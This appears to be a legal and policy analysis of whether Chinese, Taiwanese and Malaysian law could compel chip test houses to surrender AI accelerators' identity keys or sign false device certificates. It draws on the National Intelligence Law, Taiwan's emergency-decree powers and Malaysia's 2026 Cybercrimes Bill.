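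### A demand to a Chinese-owned test house

Suppose an officer from the Ministry of State Security visits a Chinese-owned test house in Suzhou that provisions accelerators for an American designer. Machines on the floor inject the keys, and an on-site facility CA signs the certificates. The officer could make several demands, some better supported by the text of the law than others.

| Demand | What the officer could cite | The plant's best objection |
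|---|---|---|
| Hand over stored device keys | Article 16, National Intelligence Law | The keys are the designer's trade secrets |
| Let officers install equipment beside the line | Articles 16 and 17 | Article 17 doesn't list production machinery |
| Add a step that copies each new key | Article 14, and perhaps the Cybersecurity Law | The step isn't "necessary", and a test house isn't a network operator |
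| Sign certificates for 500 dies recorded as scrap | Article 14 | The certificates would deceive third parties, and the purpose isn't intelligence |
| Correct the scrap count to match | Article 14 | The plant would be falsifying its own records |

The law's wording easily covers handing over stored keys. Trade secrecy is a weak objection, because Article 16 lets officers collect materials and Article 19 forbids them to leak trade secrets. Adding a step that copies the keys is also "assistance" in the ordinary sense, and an officer who needed the keys could easily call that step necessary.

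Signing certificates for unapproved chips is harder to justify. The manager could argue that help "in accordance with law" excludes acts that other laws would treat as fraud. The officer could reply that an authorised intelligence operation is lawful, so the plant's help is too. Both could cite Article 15, which allows agencies to adopt "identity protection measures", presumably cover identities for officers, after strict approval. The manager could say that because the legislature required special permission for false identities there, officers can't obtain them through a general request for help. The officer could say the article shows that intelligence work regularly involves deception.

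The legal basis for a demand also depends on its purpose. Forging or cloning an identity so that the ministry can read a foreign hospital's data is a way of collecting intelligence, and Article 10 allows the agencies to work abroad. Forging certificates to make diverted chips look legitimate serves procurement, which has little to do with the agencies' task under Article 11 of gathering information on foreign conduct that harms China. An order to do so would therefore have to rest on the broader language of Article 2, which includes economic and social development among the interests that intelligence work protects, and perhaps on the National Security Law too.

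The officer may not need to insist. Article 12 allows the agencies to form cooperative relationships with organisations and entrust work to them, and a company that hopes for subsidies or state contracts may agree. Where state funds have bought shares, as at KYEC's former Suzhou plant, a request might reach the managers through a shareholder instead of an officer.

### Refusing, appealing and telling the customer

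Most public discussion of these laws comes from the period when several governments were deciding whether to let Huawei build their 5G networks. Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, in May 2018. Yang (2019) asked other lawyers about the opinion's main claims for the *Financial Times* article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, published a detailed reply to the opinion.

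Under Article 27 of the National Intelligence Law, anyone, including a plant, may report officers who exceed their powers. The authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and report the result to the complainant, and retaliation is illegal. But the article doesn't suspend the order during the investigation, and the investigator is also part of the state.

Huawei's lawyers also argued that the Administrative Procedure Law would let Huawei sue the government if officials forced it to install a backdoor, a hidden way into its equipment. Reynolds describes this rebuttal to Clarke in *US Legal Expert*. The lawyers cited a court directory containing millions of cases in which firms had challenged official acts. Those cases show that Chinese companies do sue government bodies, but not that any company has challenged an intelligence agency's demand. A partner at a Chinese law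 firm, who asked not to be named, told Yang that there was no such case and that "China does not have such a litigation path". A Zhong Lun spokesperson answered that such disputes were rare, so the lack of published precedent was normal. Clarke made a more basic objection, telling Reynolds that "Chinese courts do not operate as a check on the state" because no Chinese institution can be independent of Communist Party leadership.

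A manager who gave in would have to decide what to tell the American designer. Article 7 requires secrecy, and the State Secrets Law also imposes a duty of secrecy on the whole of society. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) explains that a Party body, the Central Protection of State Secrets Leading Group, decides what is secret and who may disclose it. The manager therefore couldn't safely rely on a company lawyer's view that the order wasn't a state secret.

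Article 4 of the Counter-Espionage Law (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国反间谍法*, 2023) defines espionage to include obtaining or illegally providing documents, data or materials that bear on national security, even if they aren't state secrets and no spy agency is involved. A list of certificates that the plant signed for the ministry could easily qualify, so the American auditor who asked for it and the engineer who supplied it might both face investigation. Carlsson expects this law and the secrecy rules to make companies reluctant to carry out thorough checks in China. She notes that the authorities have detained several foreign professionals since the law took effect.

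None of these provisions expressly obliges the engineer to lie. But an engineer who answers every routine question and then goes silent when the auditor asks about copied keys has revealed the secret and risks detention for leaking it. Most people in that position would deny that anyone had copied keys. An auditor should therefore give very little weight to a mainland employee's denial, even if the employee is usually honest.

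### The subsidiary of a foreign company

Foreign ownership doesn't exempt a mainland plant from the National Intelligence Law. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, compares Chinese and foreign groups and concludes that the law covers every company established in China. An earlier draft of the law listed the bodies with a duty to help, such as enterprises and public institutions. The final text replaced the list with "organisations", which the firm reads as a deliberate catch-all. Carlsson agrees. The firm worked from an English version of the text and didn't consider what help the law can require, so its report supports a conclusion only about who must obey.

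Mannheimer Swartling finds that the law doesn't reach a foreign parent company, because the parent has its headquarters elsewhere and a subsidiary can't direct its owner. If the designer keeps the CA abroad, officers in Suzhou therefore have no statutory power over the people who run it. A foreign owner is also more likely than a Chinese one to object when it finds something wrong, because it depends less on Beijing.

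On Mannheimer Swartling's literal reading, the law also covers Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies abroad, though helping Chinese intelligence there could break local law. ODNI thinks the statute may force locally employed Chinese nationals at American firms to help. Carlsson warns against relying on a foreign passport for protection, because the authorities can put pressure on a foreign citizen who has relatives or property in China. A foreign subsidiary in Suzhou with mostly Chinese staff therefore has about the same legal exposure on the test floor as a Chinese-owned plant nearby. The two differ in what the head office can see from outside and what it has kept out of the plant.

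Counter-espionage rules may make the foreign owner's oversight harder. The State Council's *中华人民共和国反间谍法实施细则* (2017) count a foreign organisation's branches and representative offices in China as foreign organisations. If officials treated a subsidiary the same way, its Chinese employees might hesitate to give sensitive papers to their own managers.

In the best-known case of a foreign company complying, Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao's emails, and he received a ten-year sentence in 2005. The case is good evidence that a foreign firm will obey an order in China to disclose data it already has, but much weaker evidence that one would manufacture something false. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request, except by leaving the country. The test company KYEC did leave, although for other reasons, and its plant stayed behind.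 A company that stays can also lose control of its plant, as the Dutch managers of the chipmaker Nexperia found in Dongguan in 2025.

### Chinese-owned plants abroad

Mannheimer Swartling gives three ways a Chinese order might lawfully reach a plant abroad, such as the one in Penang. The word "organisations" could include a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries, since the law sets no geographical limit. Any Chinese citizens among the plant's managers would have a personal duty to comply. The parent in China could also use its ordinary powers as owner to direct the plant.

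The Chinese government denies that it uses the law in this way. Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, acknowledged in March 2019 that organisations must assist intelligence work but told reporters that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" when abroad. Premier Li Keqiang said that the government "did not and will not ask Chinese companies to spy on other countries". Zhong Lun argued that the law gives no territorial jurisdiction over Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and their employees. The officials' assurances are not limits in the statute, and Article 10 expressly provides for intelligence work outside China. A manager in Penang who received an illegal instruction could still cite Zhang's statement to the owner.

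Clarke thinks jurisdiction hardly matters for a wholly owned subsidiary, because the parent in China must obey the authorities and the subsidiary must obey the parent. In Penang, AMD is a minority shareholder, so instructions from the Chinese owner might have to get past directors or engineers with ties to AMD. That obstacle is only as strong as AMD's access to the provisioning line. Malaysian law may be another obstacle, since a manager who forged certificates on Beijing's instruction could be committing an offence in Malaysia. A buyer should therefore treat Chinese ownership of a plant abroad as a real risk, but a smaller one than a site in Suzhou, where staff could not turn to another country's police.

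### The dispute over Article 7

On the broad reading, Article 7 creates a general duty to obey. A few weeks after the law passed, Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called its obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing law firm, told Yang that Huawei "cannot refuse", because several laws require companies to cooperate for national security and investigations. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, goes furthest, treating Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets. That overstates the text, which doesn't mention stealing and imposes a duty to support work that someone else directs.

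Huawei claimed the opposite, that Chinese law gives the government no authority to compel backdoors. Hoffman and Kania (2018) compare this claim with the text of Article 7 in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*. The law firm Zhong Lun argued that officials have only the powers a law grants them, and that no law lets them demand a backdoor. It added that forcing malicious acts would violate the constitution's protection of privacy, and that safeguards in Chinese law protect companies' legitimate interests. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, also gave the FCC a statement, which Clarke described as largely supporting Huawei's position. *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* reprints Clarke's note, in which he disagrees.

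The argument on this side depends mostly on the phrase "in accordance with law". If the phrase means that a firm must help only where another law defines the help, an officer who wants false certificates needs such a law, and nobody in the Huawei dispute identified one. If it means only that the agency must follow its own procedures, an approved request is enough. Articles 7, 8, 14 and 16 all include the phrase, which supports the first reading a little, since the repetition would be odd if the phrase had no effect. But under that reading Article 14 would add little, because officers could ask only for help that other statutes already required.

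Zhong Lun's point about explicit powers is the relevant one for a chip plant, because the statute mentions neither backdoors nor false certificates. Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it doesn't address how Huawei must cooperate. His objection has some force, since "assistance" is a general word and statutes that use general words don't normally list every act they cover. However, Article 17 lists the kinds of property that officers may requisition, and Article 15 requires strict approval for technical surveillance. A Chinese court that wanted to limit Article 14 could reason that the legislature spelled out the most intrusive powers, so Article 14 doesn't imply others like them.

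Clifford Chance, a British firm, reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion and believed that it provided "a sound analysis", but said it wasn't authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* points out that one of the opinion's authors is a Communist Party member and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk losing their licences or going to prison. The opinion's reading may still be right, but a Chinese firm could hardly have published the opposite conclusion, so the opinion is better evidence of how the text can be read than of what Chinese lawyers think officers may do.

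Article 11 supports the defensive reading because the harm it describes comes from foreign organisations and people who work with them. Zhong Lun made a related claim that officials may demand help under counter-espionage and counter-terrorism laws only for clear and specific goals. Yang reports that China has interpreted national security broadly enough to investigate staff of non-governmental organisations and Chinese nationals who work for foreign media, which weakens that claim. An official who accepted that interpretation could fairly easily present American chip controls as a threat to national security, especially now that the 2026 supply-chain rules make supply, in the words of Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, "a core pillar of the national security framework".

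### Pressure without a statute

Several of Huawei's critics think the exact wording of the law matters little. Clarke says the state can put pressure on a company in many ways, "not at all limited to criminal prosecution". Paul Haswell, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong, told Yang that a company that refuses will face consequences "be they legal or more sinister". Carlsson, who is more measured, writes that refusal is difficult because of power relations and custom rather than any law, and that the National Intelligence Law confirmed an existing practice. The FCC's order on Huawei (2020) relied both on Chinese laws that require cooperation and on the government's "general non-adherence to the law in any event".

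There is good evidence that the Chinese state can pressure companies to follow its orders. It controls licences, state contracts and the courts, so companies without a way to resist have strong reason to comply. Regulators can also make demands of a foreign chip designer directly, as they did in 2025 when they summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The Huawei dispute produced no documented case in which officials used such pressure to make a factory falsify a product. There may have been no such order, or secrecy laws and a company's own interest in staying quiet may have hidden it.

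A Communist Party committee in a test house may be weak evidence that the plant takes instructions from the state. Many private Chinese firms have such a committee, and critics often treat it as a channel for orders, but Hawes (2022), in *Huawei*, argues that private companies have largely co-opted their committees for commercial purposes. He reports that the number of private firms with one fell by about 400,000, or 21 percent, between 2017 and 2019. The absence of a committee wouldn't reassure a buyer either, since a ministry can contact the chief executive directly.

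Even Hawes, who is sceptical about Party control, thinks that banning Huawei's equipment may be prudent. But the state has a reason to use its power sparingly. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* lists countries that restricted Chinese companies after 2017, including Australia and Sweden, which barred Huawei from their 5G networks. The law was at most one cause among several. Still, one proven forgery at a Suzhou test house could drive foreign chip designers away from the whole mainland industry. Officials who understood that would probably save such an order for a target they valued more than the plant's foreign business, such as a particular company's data or a large shipment of chips that China couldn't buy openly.

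## What Taiwanese law can require of a foundry or test house

Taiwan's government has jurisdiction over the plants that fabricate most advanced AI chips and over much of their packaging and testing. Taiwanese law requires telecoms firms, postal services and government departments to assist with surveillance and intelligence work, whereas China obliges every organisation to help intelligence officers. In peacetime, a Taiwanese officer would therefore have trouble finding a law that requires a test house to forge a chip's identity. War would change that, because the president can then override ordinary statutes by emergency decree.

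### Search warrants

A prosecutor who wants a plant's test logs, or a file of device keys, must ask a court for a search warrant. Article 128 of the Code of Criminal Procedure (reproduced by the online legal encyclopedia Legis-pedia) requires a judge to sign the warrant, which must state the case, the suspect or the things to seize, the places or electronic records to search, and an expiry date. Police need a prosecutor's approval before they can apply for one. Prosecutors used to issue these warrants themselves, and Wang (2020), in *The Evolution and Revolution of Taiwan's Criminal Justice*, lists this among the powers they have lost.

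A vague warrant is void. Legis-pedia gives the example of one that mentions only illegal items connected with drug offences. A warrant to look for "evidence of smuggling" at a test house would probably fail for the same reason. That might not help the plant much, because a court decides after an unlawful search whether to admit what it produced. Excluding the evidence helps a defendant at trial but doesn't erase copies of keys that investigators have already made.

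Device keys could be evidence in a case about cloned chips, so a valid warrant might cover them. A warrant seems much less likely to cover making false certificates, because it only lets officers search for and seize things.

### Interception and intelligence work

Officials could also try to intercept keys sent between a plant and its customer. The Communication Security and Surveillance Act, in the Ministry of Justice's English text, covers any information that people send over telecommunications equipment and reasonably expect to stay private. That probably includes data sent between a Taiwanese test house and a CA in the United States.

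In a criminal case, the prosecutor applies to a court for a surveillance warrant, and the court has 48 hours to answer. The suspected offence must carry a minimum sentence of three years or be on a list that includes some trade-secret offences. A warrant lasts up to 30 days, and the surveillance can't run for more than a year without a new application.

The rules for intelligence are looser. The head of the authority that oversees national intelligence can issue a warrant against foreign forces, hostile foreign forces and their agents for up to a year at a time. If the target has a registered address in Taiwan, a designated High Court judge must approve the warrant. In an emergency the agency can start before the judge rules, but it must stop if it doesn't get approval within 48 hours. Foreign forces include organisations that a foreign government directs or controls. An American chip designer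 wouldn't normally meet that definition, but an engineer collecting secrets for Beijing would count as an agent.

Interception would yield identity keys only if they crossed the link unencrypted.

Telecoms and postal businesses must supply equipment and staff for surveillance, and those that refuse face fines of NT$500,000 to NT$2.5 million and can lose their permits. A foundry or test house is neither. If officials intercepted its traffic, it would normally receive notice afterwards, and it could claim damages if the surveillance was illegal. The standard award is NT$1,000 to NT$5,000 a day, but a claimant can recover more by proving a larger loss.

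The National Intelligence Services Act governs the intelligence agencies, and regulations under its Article 13 list what government departments must do for them. The Interior Ministry produces the identity and household documents that intelligence staff need, and the Foreign Ministry issues their passports. These documents are presumably for cover identities, but the identities are for people rather than chips, and the state makes the documents itself. The regulations reach private companies through the communications regulator, which can require telecoms firms to help collect intelligence intercepts under an amended version.

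An agency could instead recruit someone inside a plant. Amendments from January 2020 define an "intelligence assistant" as a person whom an agency selects and directs, who understands the nature of the work, and whose role has formal approval. A test engineer could presumably accept such a role and copy keys without the employer's knowledge, so the company would have no order to challenge.

The agencies are also limited by their task, intelligence work, which the 2020 amendments define as gathering and using information that can affect national security or interests, and countering foreign spies. As in China, cloning a chip's identity to read foreign data would fit that task better than forging certificates for diverted chips.

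### Cybersecurity inspections

The Cyber Security Management Act lets officials enter some plants without a judge's approval. It applies to government-controlled companies and to "critical infrastructure" providers. The ministry in charge of each sector designates the providers, the Executive Yuan (Taiwan's cabinet) approves the designation, and the ministry notifies each company in writing. A foundry or test house would therefore know whether it had been designated, but a foreign customer might have to ask.

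The *Cyber Security Management Act* (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2025), as amended in September 2025, lets the ministry audit how a provider carries out its security plan, under a yearly programme that the cabinet approves. After a major incident, the sector's ministry can question people, demand forensic reports from independent experts and send inspectors to the site. It can also inspect contractors that run or supply the affected systems, which might include a company that maintains provisioning software for a listed plant.

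Staff may turn away inspectors who don't show identification. Otherwise, refusing an inspection carries a fine of NT$100,000 to NT$1 million (at most about US$32,000). A large foundry could easily pay that to avoid losing a customer's keys, although few companies would want to defy their regulator openly.

No article of the act lets officials demand keys or have anything signed, but an inspector might still copy any keys readable on the test floor. If a ministry commissions an outside body for an investigation, the act expressly requires that body to keep what it learns confidential.

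The act might not require a plant to report stolen keys. Providers must report incidents or face a fine of up to NT$10 million, but the act defines an incident as an event that affects how a system functions. An engineer who copied keys would leave the provisioning machine working normally. Any report would go to the ministry, and the act doesn't require the plant to tell the chip's designer.

### Mobilisation and emergency decrees

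The All-out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act of 2001 is Taiwan's legal basis for mobilising private industry to support its armed forces. According to training slides from the Defence Ministry's mobilisation agency, Article 2 divides mobilisation into a peacetime preparation stage and an implementation stage. Implementation starts when war or another emergency has arrived or is close and the president issues an emergency decree.

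Even in peacetime, officials can requisition property for drills. The 2020 version of the drill rules on property covers machinery, communications equipment and research facilities. A provisioning machine could fit that list. The equivalent article in China's National Intelligence Law does not list production machinery. A mobilisation council under the Executive Yuan must approve the plan, and the agency running the drill must issue the requisition papers to local officials at least 20 days beforehand. Separate drill rules on labour let officials call up machine operators and "technology personnel".

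Officials could use both sets of rules to take control of a machine and the people who know how to run it. This is the closest Taiwan's peacetime powers come to an assistance order. But the powers exist for rehearsing mobilisation, and officials would struggle to explain why a rehearsal needed valid certificates for chips the designer never approved.

The act contains little on requisition in an actual war. The Ministry of National Defense (2023) acknowledged that it mostly covers preparation and that its provisions on "timely requisition" after mobilisation were "insufficient". 許俊榮, in an undated article on the ministry's website, finds that the rules on who signs requisition notices are scattered across several regulations and name different authorities. He adds that no statute sets a clear penalty for people who refuse. A plant that received such a notice could therefore have reasonable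 grounds to question it, though perhaps little time to do so.

The ministry tried to fill these gaps in early 2023 with a draft that would have renamed the act and moved all readiness programmes to a war footing as soon as the president declared mobilisation (Taipei Times, 2023). The opposition Kuomintang threatened to block it over concerns about media freedom and the mobilisation of students, and the Presidential Office replied that the text wasn't final (Focus Taiwan's *Revisions to divisive mobilization act not finalized* (2023)). The All-out Defense Mobilization Agency's guidelines for 2027 and 2028, *116-117年度全民防衛動員準備綱領*, still cite the Readiness Act as their legal basis.

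As part of those preparations, the All-out Defense Mobilization Agency wants to build up military production capability in private companies and keeps track of civilian cyberwarfare experts. The tracking could put a chip plant's staff on a government list, but neither activity amounts to a power to direct what a foundry makes.

An emergency decree could supply that power. Under the Constitution's additional articles, the president may issue one, after a resolution of the Executive Yuan Council, to avert imminent danger to the state or the people or to deal with a serious financial or economic upheaval. The president must send it within 10 days to the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's legislature, for ratification, according to the mobilisation agency's outline. No court approves it in advance. According to the agency's training slides, a decree is for emergencies that neither existing law nor ordinary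 legislation can handle. It applies only for a certain time or place and can temporarily replace or change other laws.

An emergency decree is therefore the only Taiwanese instrument that could plausibly oblige a plant to sign false certificates, because it isn't limited to the categories in earlier statutes. The legislature is the main check, and a company would have to persuade it not to ratify the decree. Foreign designers would know that Taiwan had entered an emergency, but they might not learn what officials had told a particular plant to do. Taiwan would also have strong reasons not to use a decree this way, because in a war it would need the goodwill of the countries whose companies rely on those certificates.

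### Punishing people who take chip secrets

Taiwan's toughest law on chip secrets protects them from foreign states. Article 3 of the National Security Act forbids anyone to steal, copy without permission, use or leak trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, a hostile foreign force, or any organisation that one of them set up or controls. It covers employees who exceed their authorised access and people who keep material after its owner has told them to delete it. The law firm TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022) gives the penalty as 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million. Attempts are also punishable, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026).

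The Legislative Yuan passed these offences in May 2022, but they took effect only in December 2023, after the National Science and Technology Council published a list of 22 technologies (Taipei Times, 12 December). The list covers five industries, including semiconductors and information technology (Taipei Times, 7 December). The council later added ten more technologies (DIGITIMES, *Taiwan tightens tech export controls, adds 10 key technologies to protection list*).

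A device identity key may not count as a trade secret in one of these technologies. A key is a random-looking number that reveals nothing about how to make chips, so a defence lawyer could argue that it isn't technology. A prosecutor could reply that losing the keys would damage trust in Taiwan's chip industry, and the legal definition includes harm to industrial competitiveness. The software that provisions the chips, or the design of the circuit that protects the key, would more easily qualify.

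Taiwanese authorities invoked the strengthened law in late 2025 over a former TSMC executive. They acted on allegations, not court findings, that the executive may have taken confidential information to a major American competitor, according to Broughan's *Taiwan Just Invoked National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets*. Chang's *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection*, a law firm's sponsored article, describes several other recent criminal cases over semiconductor secrets and the public attention their speed attracted.

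The TSMC case suggests that the authorities will use the law even when the alleged beneficiary is a company in a friendly country. Article 3 also covers people who take secrets intending to use them abroad, whoever they work for. An engineer who copied keys for an American agency could therefore face the same charge as one who copied them for Beijing. But the TSMC allegations concern information that would help a rival manufacturer, and the law would be harder to apply to copied identity keys.

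The law reduces the risk to buyers from pressure on individual employees. Suppose Chinese officials threaten the mainland business of an engineer's family and ask the engineer for keys from a Taiwanese test house. The engineer faces at least five years in prison for agreeing, if the law covers the keys, and can go to Taiwanese police who want to stop the leak. An engineer in Suzhou given the same request could not expect such help. The deterrent is weaker if the plant doesn't record who copied what, because the engineer might reasonably expect not to be caught.

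The law does not protect against Taiwan's own government. An employee who copied keys for a Taiwanese intelligence agency, for use in Taiwan, would not be acting for any of the powers that Article 3 names.

### Blockade or seizure

If China blockaded Taiwan without landing troops, the plants would still be under Taiwanese law, probably with an emergency decree in force. Chinese officials would have no more access to a test floor than before. Finished chips with valid identities would accumulate because nobody could ship them. A broken internet connection could also cut a plant off from a certificate authority abroad. To keep production going, a designer might be tempted to let the plant sign certificates itself, but that would move a signing key to Taiwan at a bad time.

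If China seized Taiwan, whoever controlled the plants would decide in practice which law applied there. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it would probably apply its own laws rather than accept the limits that international law places on an occupying power. Plant staff would then have the same duties under China's National Intelligence Law as their counterparts in Suzhou.

China has also widened its wartime powers. Its revised National Defense Mobilization Law, which took effect on 1 October 2026, adds "expropriation" to the provisions on requisitioning civilian resources for the military, according to Focus Taiwan's *China defense mobilization law signals preparations for full-scale conflict*. Yang Tai-yuan, chairman of Secure Taiwan Associate Corp., told the news agency that the word implies confiscation and is more forcible than "requisition". Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence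 Service reports in *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) that the grounds for mobilisation now go beyond threats to sovereignty and territorial integrity. It expects the law to apply above all to a major conflict, particularly one over Taiwan. Taiwan and Ukraine both have their own reasons to stress Chinese war preparations. Both accounts concern resources in general, but it is easy to infer that the law would cover a chip plant's signing equipment.

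The value of what the new authorities found would depend on how the designer had arranged provisioning.

| What the site holds | What the new authorities could do | What limits its value |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies of identity keys | Clone chips already running in other countries | The plant may have erased them |
| A facility CA with its key in an HSM | Sign forged identities | They need the passwords or willing staff, and the designer can stop accepting that CA |
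| A connection to a CA abroad | Send false requests | The designer can cut the connection |
| Finished chips awaiting shipment | Use them with their genuine identities | The designer can reject those particular chips |
| Wafers and unfinished dies | Complete them, if the plants still run | The chips lack identities that foreign checkers accept |

Forged identities would be useless to China in its own data centres, where chips can run without proving their identity to a foreign company. They would matter only when someone abroad checked them. Even then, a seizure of the plant would be widely reported, and a chip designer could refuse every certificate the plant signed from that day on.

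The new authorities might evade a cut-off date by backdating certificates. A certificate carries whatever date the signing system puts on it, so a captured facility CA could sign one today and date it to the previous year. A checker that relied on the date alone would accept it. To catch the forgery, the designer would need a complete list, stored outside Taiwan, of the certificates the plant had issued before the seizure.

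Stored identity keys would remain useful for longer. If a plant had injected keys for several years and kept copies, the new authorities could impersonate chips that customers had already installed in Europe or America. The designer could cancel those identities only by rejecting the genuine chips too, and would need to do so urgently because customers might still be sending confidential data to machines that held such keys.

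No public source establishes whether either government has a wartime plan for signing keys. Taiwan's guidelines for 2027 and 2028 describe Chinese exercises, cyberattacks and other pressure short of war, which is a reason to consider theft before any invasion. An agent who copied the keys a year before an invasion would give Beijing the same power to impersonate chips, without an invasion to alert the designer.

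## What Malaysian and Singaporean law can require of assembly and test sites

Plants in Malaysia and Singapore, often owned by Taiwanese, American or Chinese groups, package and test chips for foreign designers. Neither country has a law like Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires every organisation to help intelligence officers. But police in both countries can demand stored data and passwords in ordinary criminal cases, and police in Singapore can do so without a judge's approval. A genuine smuggling investigation could therefore leave the police holding copies of chips' secret keys as evidence.

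### Malaysian searches

When a Malaysian police officer of at least inspector's rank searches premises under the Criminal Procedure Code, the occupier must give the officer access to computerised data. Section 116B, in *Criminal Procedure Code Amendment no. 2* (Laws of Malaysia, 2012), defines access to include passwords, encryption and decryption codes, software, hardware and "any other means required to enable comprehension" of the data.

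If a plant keeps its device keys in an encrypted file, it has to supply the password, because the police can't read the file without it. A facility CA's signing key, however, makes signatures and doesn't decrypt anything, so the police don't need it to understand the plant's data. A lawyer could therefore argue that the plant may withhold the operators' passwords for its HSM, although the police might still take the HSM as evidence. Section 116B doesn't oblige a plant to create data that doesn't exist, such as a new certificate.

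The Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 has a similar rule for searches under that act, but those would rarely involve a chip plant. Global Network Initiative's *Provision of Real-time Lawful Interception Assistance* (2017), a summary of Malaysian powers over telecoms companies, warns that officials can interpret such provisions broadly to make network operators assist with surveillance. A test house isn't a network operator, but police might still reject a narrow reading of "comprehension".

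### The Cybercrimes Bill

In July 2026, Malaysia's Parliament passed a bill that contains much broader powers and will replace the Computer Crimes Act 1997. Azmi & Associates' *Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026) reported that the bill was awaiting royal assent, after which a minister would set its starting date. The deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, still called it a bill in a later written reply to Parliament.

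ARTICLE 19's *The Cybercrimes Bill 2026 is a threat to freedom of expression* (2026), which the free-speech group wrote with two Malaysian organisations, examines the text as the government introduced it in June. Several clauses would matter to a test house:

- Clause 29 lets an officer search without a warrant after concluding that the delay in getting one would harm the investigation. Nobody reviews that conclusion.
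- Clause 30 keeps a search warrant valid despite mistakes in it. In Taiwan, by contrast, a vague warrant is void.
- Clause 36 lets officers demand passwords, codes, software or hardware to access information. Refusing carries a fine of up to RM100,000, three years in prison, or both.
- Clauses 38 and 39 let officers order someone to preserve or disclose computer data, and forbid that person to reveal the order. The fine for disobeying is up to RM1 million (about US$250,000).
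- Clause 48 extends the powers in clauses 36 and 38 to 41 to offences under other laws, which would include smuggling.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the bill as passed, confirms that any public officer, not just police, may receive these powers, as may officers of the communications regulator. The firm also notes that "service providers" must intercept communications on request. A test house probably isn't one, though a company that runs an online service for checking certificates might be.

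According to *Dewan Rakyat Passes Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026), Zahid told Parliament that the bill doesn't give investigators unrestricted powers, because they can order a company to preserve data only if they need it for an investigation and there is a risk that someone will delete, alter or destroy it. That condition would do little to protect a careful test house that erases its copies of device keys every night, because the erasure creates the risk that justifies a preservation order. The order would make the plant keep the keys, and investigators could then use a disclosure order to get them.

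The bill also makes forgery riskier for the plant's staff. Malay Mail's *Govt tables Cybercrime Bill in Parliament to replace outdated computer crimes law* (2026) reported that clause 16 covers creating or altering data so that false data will pass as authentic and people will act on it for legal purposes, with up to five years in prison in ordinary cases. Rahmat Lim & Partners give falsifying a digital certificate as an example. A device certificate that authenticates an unapproved chip fits that description well, especially if an export auditor relies on it. The offence applies only to someone who acts "without authority or lawful purpose", so an engineer who signed on an official's instructions could try that as a defence. But no clause that ARTICLE 19 or the law firm describes gives an official the power to issue such an instruction.

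Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 protects national critical information infrastructure. LHAG (2024), another law firm, noted that the bill that became the act covered people of any nationality, inside or outside the country, if the infrastructure was at least partly in Malaysia. The act's main duties would apply to a test house only if it were part of that infrastructure. In that case, the Cybercrimes Bill would raise the penalty for most computer offences against it to up to ten years in prison, even if nobody was hurt.

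### Security areas, official secrets and permits

The National Security Council Act 2016 comes closest to a power of requisition. It lets the government declare part of the country a security area, where security forces may search without a warrant and take temporary possession of buildings and movable property. In principle, they could take over a test floor and keep the machines running with any staff who agreed to stay. A foreign designer would probably hear about a declaration covering an industrial park.

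The Official Secrets Act 1972 lets officials classify documents, and anyone who passes on a classified one faces at least a year in prison. Even under current law, the plant couldn't safely show the designer a demand for keys if police had classified it. Zahid assured Parliament that the Cybercrimes Bill doesn't override this act.

Export permits give officials another source of leverage. On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or shipping them through the country, would need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. Every chip that a Penang test house finishes for a foreign customer has to leave Malaysia, so the ministry could stop the plant's business within weeks by delaying permits. It is uncertain whether officials would treat a chip as American if an American company designed it and a Taiwanese foundry made it. Exporting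 chips without a required permit is also a clear offence that police can investigate.

### A key seizure in Penang

Suppose customs officers at Port Klang open a container of "used computer parts" and find 300 AI accelerators with their serial numbers scratched off. Each chip still presents a valid device certificate from a test plant in Penang. The plant's machines generate the identity keys and write them into the chips, and the plant keeps copies for 30 days in case a batch needs rework. It tests 1,000 chips a day, so its server holds 30,000 private keys at any time. The key for the plant's certificate authority (CA) is in a hardware security module (HSM).

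The police want to know whether the plant leaked the chips and who should have received them. They could learn both from a list of certificates and the shipping records. Even if they suspected cloning, they could test a seized chip using its public key, so they don't need any private keys.

But investigators rarely know in advance which files matter, and leaving data behind gives a suspect time to destroy it, so they would probably copy the whole server. Section 116B entitles them to any password they need to read the copy, so they would leave with 30,000 device keys. If they also took the HSM, they would need the operators' passwords to sign certificates with it. Clause 36 of the Cybercrimes Bill would make it harder to refuse to hand over those passwords than section 116B does.

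Nobody has lied or forged anything, and all 30,000 certificates are true. Yet the police now hold copies of the keys, so the safety of those chips depends on everyone who can open the evidence:

- Forensic staff and outside contractors could copy the keys, as could anyone who broke into the police network.
- Other agencies might receive the data. Zahid told Parliament that the National Cyber Security Agency would coordinate the police's work with the communications regulator, the central bank and other technical agencies.
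- Prosecutors would normally have to show the defence the evidence they rely on. The accused smugglers have more use for cloned identities than anyone else in the case, and a prosecutor who doesn't know what the keys do may not ask the court to restrict them.

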